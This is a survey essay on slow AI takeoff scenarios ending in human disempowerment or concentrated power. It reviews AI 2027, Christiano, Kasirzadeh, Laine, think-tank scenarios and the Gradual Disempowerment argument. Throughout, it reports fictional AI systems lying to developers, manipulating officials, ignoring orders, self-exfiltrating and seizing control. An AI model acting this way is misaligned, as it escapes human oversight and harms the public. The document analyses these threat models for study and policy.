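# Slow AI Takeoff Scenarios That End in Human Disempowerment or Concentrated Power

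## How the argument over fast and slow AI futures began

In slow AI takeoff scenarios, artificial intelligence (AI) overtakes human ability over years or decades, and most people still end up with little say over how they live. Researchers use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months. The best-known warnings about AI describe fast takeoffs, in which a machine or its owners take control before anyone else can react. The usual reply is that real technologies spread slowly. Slow scenarios assume this is true of AI and still end badly.

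Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by firms, governments and households, as distinct from its invention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the path from invention to widespread use into stages. First, someone develops a method, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Then someone builds a product on it, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps for themselves, and only later do people change their habits and organisations restructure around it. Each stage can take much longer than the one before.

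The remaining terms concern power. Leverage is what people can withhold (work, taxes, military service, votes, consent) that makes powerful actors take account of them. For example, a government that depends on income tax has to care whether people work. Accountability is the ability of ordinary people to question, constrain and remove those who decide for them, so a right of removal that nobody can use does not count. Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It is relative if they stay well off and absolute if they cannot meet basic needs.

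Power concentration means that a very small group of humans gains control over decisions that many people used to share. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours writes in its problem profile *Extreme power concentration* that almost everyone outside the group would have "no meaningful say in decisions that shape their lives and futures". This is one form of disempowerment, but people can also lose their influence without any human group gaining it, if AI systems end up in charge or if nobody does.

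### The loop in AI 2027

Most of this argument refers back to the fast scenario in *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, and Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. *AI 2027* narrates the coming years month by month, as a forecast, and was written after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It found readers well outside the field, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

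The story in AI 2027 depends on a loop in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that is good at AI research and uses it to build better AI, which then works on the next version. AI 2027 tracks this with a progress multiplier, which compares the company's algorithmic progress (better training methods, as opposed to more chips) with what its human staff would manage alone. In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, so one week yields a week and a half of progress. A system named Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027. By March the company is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but the multiplier only reaches 4 because faster coding does little for the other bottlenecks in research. It reaches 10 by June and about 50 in September with Agent-4, which is roughly a year of algorithmic progress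 every week.

Overall AI progress speeds up by less than those multipliers, which apply only to algorithms. Better algorithms account for about half of ordinary AI progress. The other half comes from additional computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. The tenfold multiplier in June therefore makes AI as a whole improve about five times faster.

In the version where nobody slows down, AI 2027 describes a fast takeoff, with nine months between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the progress they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, with median estimates somewhat later. At a fifth of the speed, one year of progress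 would take five, which is a slow takeoff, so the range of uncertainty around the most famous fast scenario includes slow ones.

### The race ending

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's safety researchers have evidence by October 2027 that Agent-4 is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. The White House, alarmed by the memo and the company's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of executives and officials to manage OpenBrain jointly. The committee must decide whether the company should stop using its best system while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

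In the "race" ending, development continues. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, around its own goals, and the humans cannot follow the research well enough to notice. Agent-5 gains influence mostly by being useful. It advises cabinet members and generals, manages job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced, and convinces the military that China's weapons leave no time for caution. In 2029 the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace treaty that is secretly a bargain between the two systems, and a successor they designed together replaces both. In mid-2030 that successor releases biological weapons in the major cities and uses drones to kill the survivors.

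Even this scenario includes a long period of comfortable disempowerment before the killing begins. The AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind the scenario, places the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of control in December 2027, during a holiday season of booming growth and friendlier politics than usual. For the next two and a half years, most people are rich, managers only appear to manage, and no one could take back control if they tried.

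### The slowdown ending, and who governs at its close

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying, shuts it down and starts building weaker systems whose written reasoning humans can read. The company loses its lead as a result. To win it back, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

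One project now dominates, and the Oversight Committee runs it. The committee has five to ten technology executives, from OpenBrain and the companies merged into it, and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the "Spec", the document that sets the AIs' goals and rules. Every member can read the logs of the others' dealings with the AIs, so that none of them can use superhuman AI to plot against the rest. These checks do protect the members from one another, but outsiders can mainly just hope that an insider will leak.

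In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending. Unlike that ending's superintelligence, this one reliably does what its operators intend, though this leaves open whose intentions count. It makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, which betrays the Chinese government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The American system reports the deal truthfully to the White House, while the public hears only of a peace treaty and is delighted.

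During the 2028 presidential campaign, the committee gives both major parties equal access to AI advice, partly on principle and partly because it fears whistleblowers. The opposition candidate wants Congress, not an unelected committee, to control the AIs. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and wins easily. By 2029 there is a basic income, poverty is disappearing even in developing countries, and almost all government revenue is on course to come from AI companies, much as a poor country's might come from oil. A superintelligent surveillance system mostly targets real crime. In 2030 the AIs orchestrate a bloodless coup in China, elections follow, and countries join a world government that is branded as the United Nations but obviously controlled by the United States.

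So who is in charge? Formally, an elected president, Congress and the new world body. But the AIs are spread through government, industry and the military, and the committee of ten to twenty people that controlled them in 2028 has the hard power. It has simply not interfered much with elections. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this arrangement cannot last, since people would eventually realise what the committee has and demand it back, and they give two ways it could break:

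- Some members prefer a world where power is widely shared, or warn Congress about colleagues who do not. A divided committee cannot turn all the AIs to one side's use, so Congress regains real influence, and control may pass from there to the public.
- Ambitious members purge or buy off the others and use the AIs to end democracy, possibly behind a democratic façade. They could then probably hold power indefinitely. This is entrenchment, the point at which those who lost out can no longer reverse the distribution of power.

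The authors call both plausible and decline to choose between them. They add that the struggle would most likely have happened in 2028, and that by 2030 the committee's members would know the outcome even if nobody else did. Voters have little role in this. Congress couldn't do much against a united committee, so democracy returns only if enough of the people at the top want it, or at least fail to agree.

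The same group has described this ending in very different ways. The AI Futures Project's launch announcement, *Our first project*, called it "utopia (sort of)". The group's short summary of the scenario used the heading "OpenBrain Committee Takeover", but noted that the committee uses its power in ways largely good for the world. *AI 2040*, the group's 2026 proposal for delaying superintelligence, opens by saying that the earlier work predicted "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Alexander's version, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), is "oligarchy or extinction". Both 2026 descriptions are harsher than the 2025 text, in which the committee might still have handed back power, and they show how poorly the group now regards the good ending of its forecast.

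### Three questions inside one reply

The common reply to all this is that technology changes only as fast as people adopt it, and that economics, infrastructure and people's need to adapt slow adoption, as they did with electrification, the car and the internet. Narayanan made this case with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, and the technology publisher O'Reilly restated it for a wider audience. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a notice for a talk Narayanan gave at Harvard, the effects of advanced AI, "even if transformative, will unfold slowly". This view can easily lead to the comforting conclusion that courts, parliaments, unions and schools will have time to adjust.

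The forecasters went after the premise. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* they answered that they expect a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do become moot. Fair enough, as a dispute about speed. But it leaves the comforting conclusion alone, and that conclusion runs together three questions:

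1. How fast does AI improve?
2. How fast does it spread into use?
3. Who holds power at the end?

In the forecast, AI improves quickly but diffuses slowly. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 in-house, procurement rules slow the Pentagon's use of AI, and the public sees the best systems long after insiders do. The Oversight Committee takes shape during this lag, half a year before the public gets any superhuman system. Slow diffusion doesn't prevent this and arguably helps, since few people outside know what there is to object to.

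The third question is separate from the first two. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the related point that gradual impacts do not show that a technology is continuous with earlier ones, because a slow transformation can still differ in kind. Gradual change also does not imply that anyone remains answerable. The table below treats improvement and diffusion together as "pace" and gives a logically consistent future for each combination.

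| | Those who decide still answer to ordinary people | Those who decide no longer answer to them |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | The slowdown ending, if the committee gives up control to Congress and then the public | The race ending; also the slowdown ending, if the committee keeps control |
| **Slow** | AI spreads over decades, and voters, courts and parliaments keep their hold on those who use it | AI spreads over decades while states and firms come to need people less, or while a small group tightens its grip year by year |

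The slowdown ending appears in both columns of the top row. Its pace is the same in each case, down to the month, and its placement depends only on what the committee does. Pace therefore does not settle the outcome, though slower change might well improve the odds by allowing more elections, more lawsuits and more chances to notice a mistake. The forecasters now want a delay, but their plan, as Axios describes it, also forces more transparency on the laboratories and spreads power across more companies and countries, which suggests that they do not consider delay sufficient.

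*Advanced AI possible futures*, a July 2025 study by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has already sorted five scenarios on a grid by how fast AI progresses and how centralised its development is. Centralisation is similar to accountability but not the same. Twenty rival companies in twenty countries could all build AI and ignore the public, while a single state project could answer to a parliament able to shut it down.

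### Which works answer the forecast

Not all the slow-takeoff arguments presented as rebuttals of the forecast *AI 2027* were written in response to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay came out in the same month as the forecast and stated a rival view independently. They compared the two views directly in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The two camps also wrote a joint article. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts radical change within a decade with gradual, year-on-year improvement.

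The two best-known arguments for a slow loss of influence also began independently of the forecast. The paper on gradual disempowerment, which argues that replacing people with AI step by step can end human influence without any sudden seizure of power, dates from January 2025, more than two months before the forecast. The essays on the intelligence curse draw on the experience of oil states to argue that states and firms living off AI income lose their incentive to invest in people, and this argument does not depend on the forecast's scenario. Readers now use both as answers to the forecast. They answer the claim that only a sudden takeover is worth worrying about, but they are not evidence that the research loop will stall, and a person could consistently believe in both the loop and the slow erosion.

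## Slow scenarios that end with people losing control

In *What failure looks like*, published six years before AI 2027, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a slow scenario that many later ones resemble. He thought the stock image of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong. His essay gives no dates. In its first half, nobody attacks anyone, and people do get richer for a while.

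### When the numbers improve and control weakens

The story rests on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Bob can't use trial and error to learn whether electing Alice would help create the society he wants, because that takes an understanding of why things turn out well. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and growing rich on paper with having effective control over resources. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it makes institutions much better at hitting measurable targets, which widens the gap between the targets and what people wanted from them.

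From there events run roughly like this:

1. Companies, police forces and legislatures use AI to pursue measurable stand-ins for what people care about, such as profit or a low number of complaints. Results improve.
2. The stand-ins come apart from the real goals. More and more profit comes from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces bring complaints down by suppressing them and by hiding their own failures.
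3. People notice and respond with better measures and ad hoc bans on manipulation. For a while this works.
4. The system becomes too complicated for human reasoning to correct. People hand that job to AI as well, which learns it by trial and error against yet another measurable goal. Large reforms now meet resistance from millions of systems, each pursuing its own simple target.

Between the third and fourth steps, people lose their leverage but keep all their formal rights. Investors still own shares, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has changed something. Legislators still pass laws in response to voters, but they design them to look like solutions. Some countries slow AI development, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Populist movements sense that something is wrong but don't know what to target, and educated people sincerely disagree because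 the early stages look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. By the end, human values are only one of many forces shaping society, and not an especially strong one.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the AI systems to 100 billion employees who do the world's work. In his scenario, people can't just switch the systems off by that stage, because they have no other way to get the work done and the systems are powerful enough to stop them. Eventually the change becomes permanent, because almost no one "doing anything in the world", by which he mostly meant the AIs, wants to reverse it.

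The fourth step is the weak point. If developers could build AI that honestly helps people judge whether a policy is working, people might be able to correct AI systems quickly enough to keep up with them. Christiano accepts this and offers the essay as a warning about what happens if we fail to build obedient AI. He expected the problems to be worse when progress is fast but was scared "even if we have several years". People living through the story would also find it hard to test, since a country in his second step would look, for a long time, much like one where the figures are improving because life is improving.

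In the second half of the essay, AI systems do end up in charge. Training keeps whatever scores well, and scoring well helps a system that seeks influence to gain it. Such systems start by being useful, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off failures across many automated systems at once, and the survivors face powerful machines they cannot get rid of. Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders find that an order has been ignored, and their attempt to respond runs into the same problem. He wrote that he did not know how often training would produce systems like this.

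### Small harms that add up to a collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Her example is a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

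AI in this 2040 scenario is not superintelligent. Assistants and agents run household devices, manage city resources and do a lot of office work. They also maintain and improve themselves, so the new jobs people expected never appear in large numbers. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments consider a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, but companies resist the taxes it would need and it falls short. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake video and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Democracies now watch their citizens much as autocracies do, so people censor themselves.

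Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. After years of fakery, people do not trust one another or their governments enough to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail too. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

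In this scenario, the weakening is slow, but the collapse could be as quick as anything in AI 2027. Ordinary people lose their leverage years before the collapse, when their work is no longer necessary and they cannot win an income to replace it. No one takes over from them, and the scenario ends without anyone in control.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. One is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, so this collapse need not be final either. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but poor evidence that recovery is impossible, since most economies did recover.

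The other objection is that nobody could track so many small harms or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity realistic and proposes watchdogs in each sector that share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system. But she does not say where the breaking point is, and she leaves the simulations that might find it to later work. For now, there is no reliable way to distinguish a society heading toward her 2040 scenario from one with temporary problems.

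### Keeping the job and losing the work

Governments adapt a good deal more in the year-by-year story by Rudolf Laine (2025), in *A history of the future, 2025-2040*. By about 2030 AI is far beyond any human at mathematics and code, but only about as good as people at long projects where success is hard to define. Humans still make the strategic decisions in companies and governments, and delegate more of them each year. For ordinary workers in rich countries, the important events are these:

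- **2028:** Some American Democrats want a law that keeps humans "in the loop" in many company and government functions. Critics object that people would merely rubber-stamp AI output for a salary. The cleverer supporters reply that this is the point, and that it amounts to "UBI through bullshit jobs". Republicans oppose the idea and win the presidency, while the European Union passes a milder version.
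- **Around 2030:** Office workers attend a meeting, check on the AIs, approve whatever the law or their contract says they must approve, and are done in a few hours. Mass layoffs are rare, because companies are profitable and firing people brings online mobs and the loss of knowledge that nobody had written down. But companies no longer hire or replace people who retire, and they swap foreign contractors for AI. The young lose out, as do countries such as India and the Philippines that sold services abroad.
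- **2031–32:** The American economy grows by 5 per cent a year, yet a full basic income still looks too expensive. Europe has built large hierarchies of posts in which AI does all the work.
- **2030–33:** The rules start to give way. Firms that keep human staff compete with firms that have none, and many AI-run companies move to countries with looser laws.

So institutions adapt in ways that protect incomes fairly well, at least for people who already have jobs, but give workers little leverage. A strike by people who rubber-stamp AI decisions would cost their employer almost nothing, and if they are paid only because a law requires it, they could lose their salaries if the law is repealed.

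China's version is harsher. By 2028, AI checks almost every digital message in the country, and organising dissent online has become virtually impossible. In the early 2030s, the Communist Party creates many more posts for people whose other careers have vanished. It also starts converting most of the military to AI so that unrest among human soldiers can't threaten its control, which removes one of the oldest forms of leverage over a government, soldiers' ability to refuse orders.

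Later in the scenario, after a power struggle, the Party commits to the permanent existence of at least one billion Han Chinese with the freedom to have children, so people survive because their rulers have decided they should. In the discussion below the scenario, Laine said the American outcome similarly depends on political leaders seeing themselves as freedom-loving people. He compared this with eighteenth-century Britain, where, according to the historian Christopher Brown, early opposition to slavery owed more to Britons' image of themselves as a free nation than to concern for the enslaved. Laine also expected the American government to keep the AI companies subordinate, which leaves power with a governing elite and makes everyone else dependent on how that elite sees itself.

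Even the elite may not stay in control for long. Near the end, Laine imagines a thousand people giving orders to a thousand obedient AIs. Some orders bring the people who gave them more power than others do, the successful patterns grow, and over time the world comes to reflect "what propagates fastest" more than what anybody wanted. A reader objected that spreading slightly faster usually brings only a slight advantage, and that many values are compatible with spreading fast, so competition need not eliminate them. Laine called this a good point but replied that more intelligence in the world would make competition tighter. He thought that both ruthless competition and a permanently fixed order were plausible in the long run. He presents the deliberately specific scenario as one way things might go if current trends continue.

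Fernando Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, describes a similar outcome without the make-work jobs. His blog post is a flowchart without dates or probabilities. If AI never becomes massively better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks but still automates almost all jobs, the result is a "Permanent Underclass", in which human work adds nothing to production and all income comes from owning capital or from welfare. Most of the gains go to people who collect rents, unless governments adopt reforms in the tradition of Henry George, who wanted to tax the value of land. Education no longer improves anyone's prospects, and people's place in life depends on how much capital they had when the change came.

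If some jobs resist automation, the flowchart leads to "Enduring Complementarity" instead. Workers lose some bargaining power, nearly everyone becomes a manager of some sort, and most people are fine. That is a very large difference in outcome to base on one technical fact. Borretti also leaves out politics, and does not explain why a majority living on welfare would not vote for the reform he mentions.

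People might lose control because they are too well entertained to try to keep it. *A medium scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) was written in response to AI 2027's call for alternative timelines. In it, AI reaches the level of a very capable person and stops there, because anything smarter would need an unaffordable amount of computing power. Social media companies fill their apps with AI-made content, and humanity settles into comfort with "all boredom amused". The writers meant this as the end of human endeavour, not extinction, although in the comments they expected birth rates to fall sharply. A reader pointed out that any group that still chose to have children would grow exponentially. The same argument applies to politics, up to a point, since a minority that stayed interested would face no competition.

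### Companies that governments cannot refuse

People can also lose influence while AI still needs their help. *The future of AI*, the web edition of a five-scenario study by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, calls a future "gradual" if AI never takes over its own development and progress levels off into narrower, specialised systems. Two of the five scenarios fit this description, and each has two endings.

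In "Plateau", AI progress stalls by late 2026 as companies run short of good data and investors' money, and their systems learn to trick the software that grades them. (No such stall has happened so far.) In 2027 the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, gambles on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used.

If the gamble fails, the result is "A bright winter". AI shares crash, but freely available models keep prices low, doctors learn to cross-check what AI recommends, and most people have time to adapt. By 2029 AI is just another tool. This is the most comfortable ending in any of these stories, and it happens more because AI is limited than because of anything governments do.

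If the gamble succeeds, "Decentralised mayhem" follows. A rival soon releases an equally good model that anyone can download. European governments decline to restrict such models because their public services rely on them. In December 2027 a research group strips out the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking hits retailers and city governments. Protesters fill the capitals, and people keep their votes throughout the scenario, but neither protests nor votes can recall a model that has already spread across the internet. The European Union creates a cyber police force with emergency powers, and the United States, the EU and China all ban the open publication of large models. Small businesses have to buy protection from companies that sell closed AI.

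The other gradual scenario, "Big AI", is about dependence. AI agents become part of daily life and still need human oversight, but five American companies dominate the market, and in 2027 Washington restricts the largest open models. The endings then split over whether Europe has anywhere else to go:

- In "The agent economy", the EU requires publicly funded models to be open, and a European company trains one that rivals the best American systems on most popular tasks. One American firm carries out its threat to leave Europe. The other four stay.
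- In "Silicon blackmail", the American order claims to apply abroad too, and most open alternatives disappear. When the firms hint that they might leave, the European Commission refuses to give in. Within weeks they begin to pause their services, and the continent struggles to keep essential systems running.

AI is about equally capable in both endings, so what changes the balance of power is having a second supplier.

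The PDF edition of *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) has a different version of the blackmail story, in which three companies dominate and the EU, after months of talks, weakens its planned data rules in return for minor concessions. In 2028 several American states propose audits of the AI that employers and lenders use, and the companies threaten to stop operating there. No state wants to be the one that loses service. By 2029 elections still take place and the opposition still speaks, but legislators write rules that will not provoke the companies. Accountability fails because the politicians whom voters can remove cannot constrain the companies.

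Companies that withdrew would give up a whole continent's revenue, and each would be tempted to stay and take over its rivals' customers, which is more or less what happens in "The agent economy". The threat to withdraw works only if the companies act together. In the PDF edition they coordinate their response to the EU, and in the web edition there are rumours of informal agreements not to compete. Both blackmail endings therefore make the further assumption that competition law has already failed, which is possible.

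Institutions achieve the most in "Diplomacy", a Centre for Future Generations scenario that is not gradual by the study's definition. AI speeds up its own improvement until a rogue system copies itself onto rented servers and steals about $140,000. The scare leads to international cooperation, and by late 2031 the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty. Under it, companies need a licence to build advanced AI and pay a 25 per cent tax, and the treaty countries share the revenue according to population and need. In 2032 the world economy grows by 7 per cent a year and governments redistribute wealth on a large scale. Yet only a few companies hold licences, and many people worry about how much power those companies have.

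### Where power ends up

These works are scenarios, not forecasts like AI 2027 or plans like AI 2040, which Astral Codex Ten calls a wish list. Christiano thought his picture was more realistic than the usual one but added that any precise vision of catastrophe "will necessarily be highly unlikely". Özcan and colleagues write scenarios "rather than predicting a single outcome", so that policymakers can test their plans against several futures. The stories are therefore weak evidence about how likely a slow loss of control is, and are more useful for finding the step at which it would happen.

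The table sorts the endings by who has control. AI systems take charge in only one ending, which requires AI that seeks influence for itself. The other endings don't require this, and several could happen with AI that does exactly what its owners want. Laine's scenario appears twice because who has control changes over time.

| Who has control | Ending | Step at which people lose leverage | What the author offers it as |
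|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Christiano, first half | People leave the correction of AI systems to other AI systems | Warning |
| Nobody | Kasirzadeh's collapse in 2040 | Jobs disappear and companies resist the taxes for a basic income | Thought experiment in support of a hypothesis |
| Nobody | "Decentralised mayhem", Centre for Future Generations | Hackers get a model that no government can recall | Exploration |
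| Nobody | Laine, long run | Competition rewards whatever spreads fastest | Specific guess from current trends |
| AI systems | Christiano, second half | Automated institutions stop following human orders | Warning |
| A few people | Laine, 2030s | Work becomes ceremonial and the Chinese state automates its army | Specific guess from current trends |
| A few people | "Silicon blackmail", Özcan and colleagues | Governments cannot do without a few companies' AI | Exploration |
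| A few people | "Permanent Underclass", Borretti | Human work stops earning an income | Map of possibilities |
| Many people still have a say | "A bright winter" and "The agent economy", Centre for Future Generations | None: AI stays limited, or Europe has a second supplier | Exploration |
| Many people still have a say | "Enduring Complementarity", Borretti | None, though workers lose some bargaining power | Map of possibilities |

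## How economies, states and cultures can stop answering to people

Christiano, Kasirzadeh and Laine each tell one story about a slow loss of influence. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a general reason why such stories might come true. They argue that markets, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well because none of them could run without people, and that AI could remove this need. A shorter version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025 as a position paper, which argues for a view rather than reporting an experiment.

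The case consists of six claims:

1. Large systems such as governments and markets mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep the systems that way explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
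4. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people end up disempowered, possibly to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive.

As in several earlier scenarios, every AI system could do what its operator asked while society as a whole drifted away from what people want.

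The first claim is modest and well supported. Institutions have produced wars and pollution, but 80,000 Hours' profile *Gradual disempowerment* points out that the human population has also grown, become richer and lived longer under them. The remaining claims are harder to support.

### Control that nobody has to exercise

People exercise explicit control when they deliberately try to change an institution's behaviour, for example by voting, striking, boycotting a company or refusing to work in an industry they dislike. They also have implicit control, without intending it, because an institution that relies on human work has to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to turn up, whatever its leaders think of them.

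Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas keep a long supply chain going, mostly out of self-interest. They don't need to care about the customer, because the customer pays them, usually with money earned by working. If AI does the customer's work instead, the customer runs out of money, and suppliers have no particular reason to keep providing the coffee.

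The authors think the implicit kind of control may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it. That is plausible, but if people have never lived without it, nobody has observed what the third claim predicts. The closest examples are states that live off oil, which need their citizens' taxes less than other states do, but even they need human clerks and police.

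Explicit control could weaken too, though the reason is less obvious because automation doesn't take away anyone's right to vote. Many deliberate acts are effective because others depend on the people taking them. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers, and a boycott hurts when the boycotters do much of the spending. An industry that people avoid on moral grounds has trouble finding staff until competent AI can do the work. Voting is the hardest case for the argument, because a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. But an election result only matters if officials, courts and police carry it out, so whether votes lose their power depends on what happens to the state.

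### An economy that can do without workers and customers

Kulveit and colleagues begin by noting that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP in the United States, and pay for work about 60 per cent. They describe the share going to pay as remarkably stable for over a century. Most economic activity therefore involves people both as consumers and as workers.

The second figure now looks less stable. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share at 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947, compared with 63.9 per cent in early 2000. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), an official data series, shows that the share in the third quarter was 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier. The bureau's figures measure pay as a share of output in non-farm businesses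 only, so they are not exactly comparable with the 60 per cent figure, which covers the whole economy.

The timing of this fall doesn't fit the thesis. Fortune (2026) gives an average labour share of 55.6 per cent for the decade so far, so much of the fall since 2000 probably happened before AI could do many people's jobs. A falling labour share means only that workers get a smaller share of income, and the rest may go to human shareholders, who can still spend it on things people want. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track an AI share of GDP, separate from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes.

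When earlier machines took over narrow tasks like weaving or washing clothes, people moved to more complex work. Even a calculator needs a person to decide which sum to do. AI can increasingly do the arithmetic and also judge when it is useful, which leaves people less work to move to. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI takes over every task within a fixed time. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The model assumes full automation, so it isn't evidence that full automation will happen. But if the model is roughly right, rising wages would give little assurance that wages won't collapse later.

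Four pressures would push firms towards AI. The first is competition, because a company that lets AI choose its investments and suppliers will decide faster, and eventually better, than a rival that waits for human approval. The second is that AI is easier to scale than staff. An expert needs years of training, but anyone with enough computing power can copy a trained model. The third is the law, which requires employers to provide minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for people but has few equivalents for AI. The fourth, anticipatory disinvestment, begins before AI can do the job. If firms and students expect AI to take over a skill, they stop paying to teach or learn it, and the switch to AI comes sooner.

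The gaps in the law can be checked today, but the other three pressures are mainly predictions from incentives. Those predictions are more convincing about people handing tasks to AI than about people handing over control. A firm that loses money by waiting for human approval has a good reason to stop waiting, but no reason to give away its profits. The 80,000 Hours profile suggests how handing over tasks could still lead to a loss of control. In its scenario, a financial firm's AI beats human traders, so competitors adopt AI too. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had a far better strategy. The directors still have the right to overrule the AI, but using that right has become very expensive.

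In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, people live on investments, government payments or a basic income while the share of the economy that serves them shrinks. For example, if consumers spend three times as much as today but the economy grows a hundredfold, their share falls from 70 per cent to about 2 per cent. The rest might go into building computing infrastructure for purposes no human cares about. Measured growth would be high throughout, but Kulveit and colleagues still count this as an enormous loss because people could no longer direct the economy towards what they want.

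In absolute disempowerment, AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and businesses could stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use. Some things might still be cheap, such as entertainment in virtual worlds or drugs that produce pleasant moods. The paper compares these people to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they do not understand or influence. The comparison is imperfect because farmers have a reason to feed cattle, and it is not clear who would have a reason to feed these people.

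### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes, labour and military service. A government that needs educated workers and motivated soldiers has reasons to build schools and extend rights. Kulveit and colleagues say this need pushed autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both into democracies after two generations. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author, said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours.

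The paper discusses three things that citizens supply to the government, starting with tax revenue. If AI produces most of the income, the government can fund itself by taxing AI profits, and it loses a practical reason to keep its citizens skilled and productive.

The second is security. A government that relies on human police and soldiers can't antagonise them, or the part of the population they come from, too much, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance weaken both checks, and they might let a state shut down unrest before it puts any pressure on the government.

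The third is the law and its administration. People use their judgement to write laws, interpret them and decide how strictly to apply them. If AI takes over much of this work, the law could become too complex for anyone to use without AI. Citizens can question a human official, but they might need AI to review a decision made by AI.

Governments would have their own reasons to replace people with AI. Countries that rely on human soldiers and planners may fall behind rivals that don't. AI administrators work around the clock, and AI systems that the government successfully controls do not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Citizens would welcome an end to bribery, but they have sometimes depended on officials who objected.

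In the relative version, life under such a state could be pleasant, with less crime and better public services. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In the absolute version, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance to manage. History supports the idea that dependence on citizens has restrained governments. The claims that AI will end this dependence and that governments will then behave worse rest on an argument about incentives. Habit, law and the beliefs of the people in office also restrain governments, and the paper doesn't estimate how well these would work on their own.

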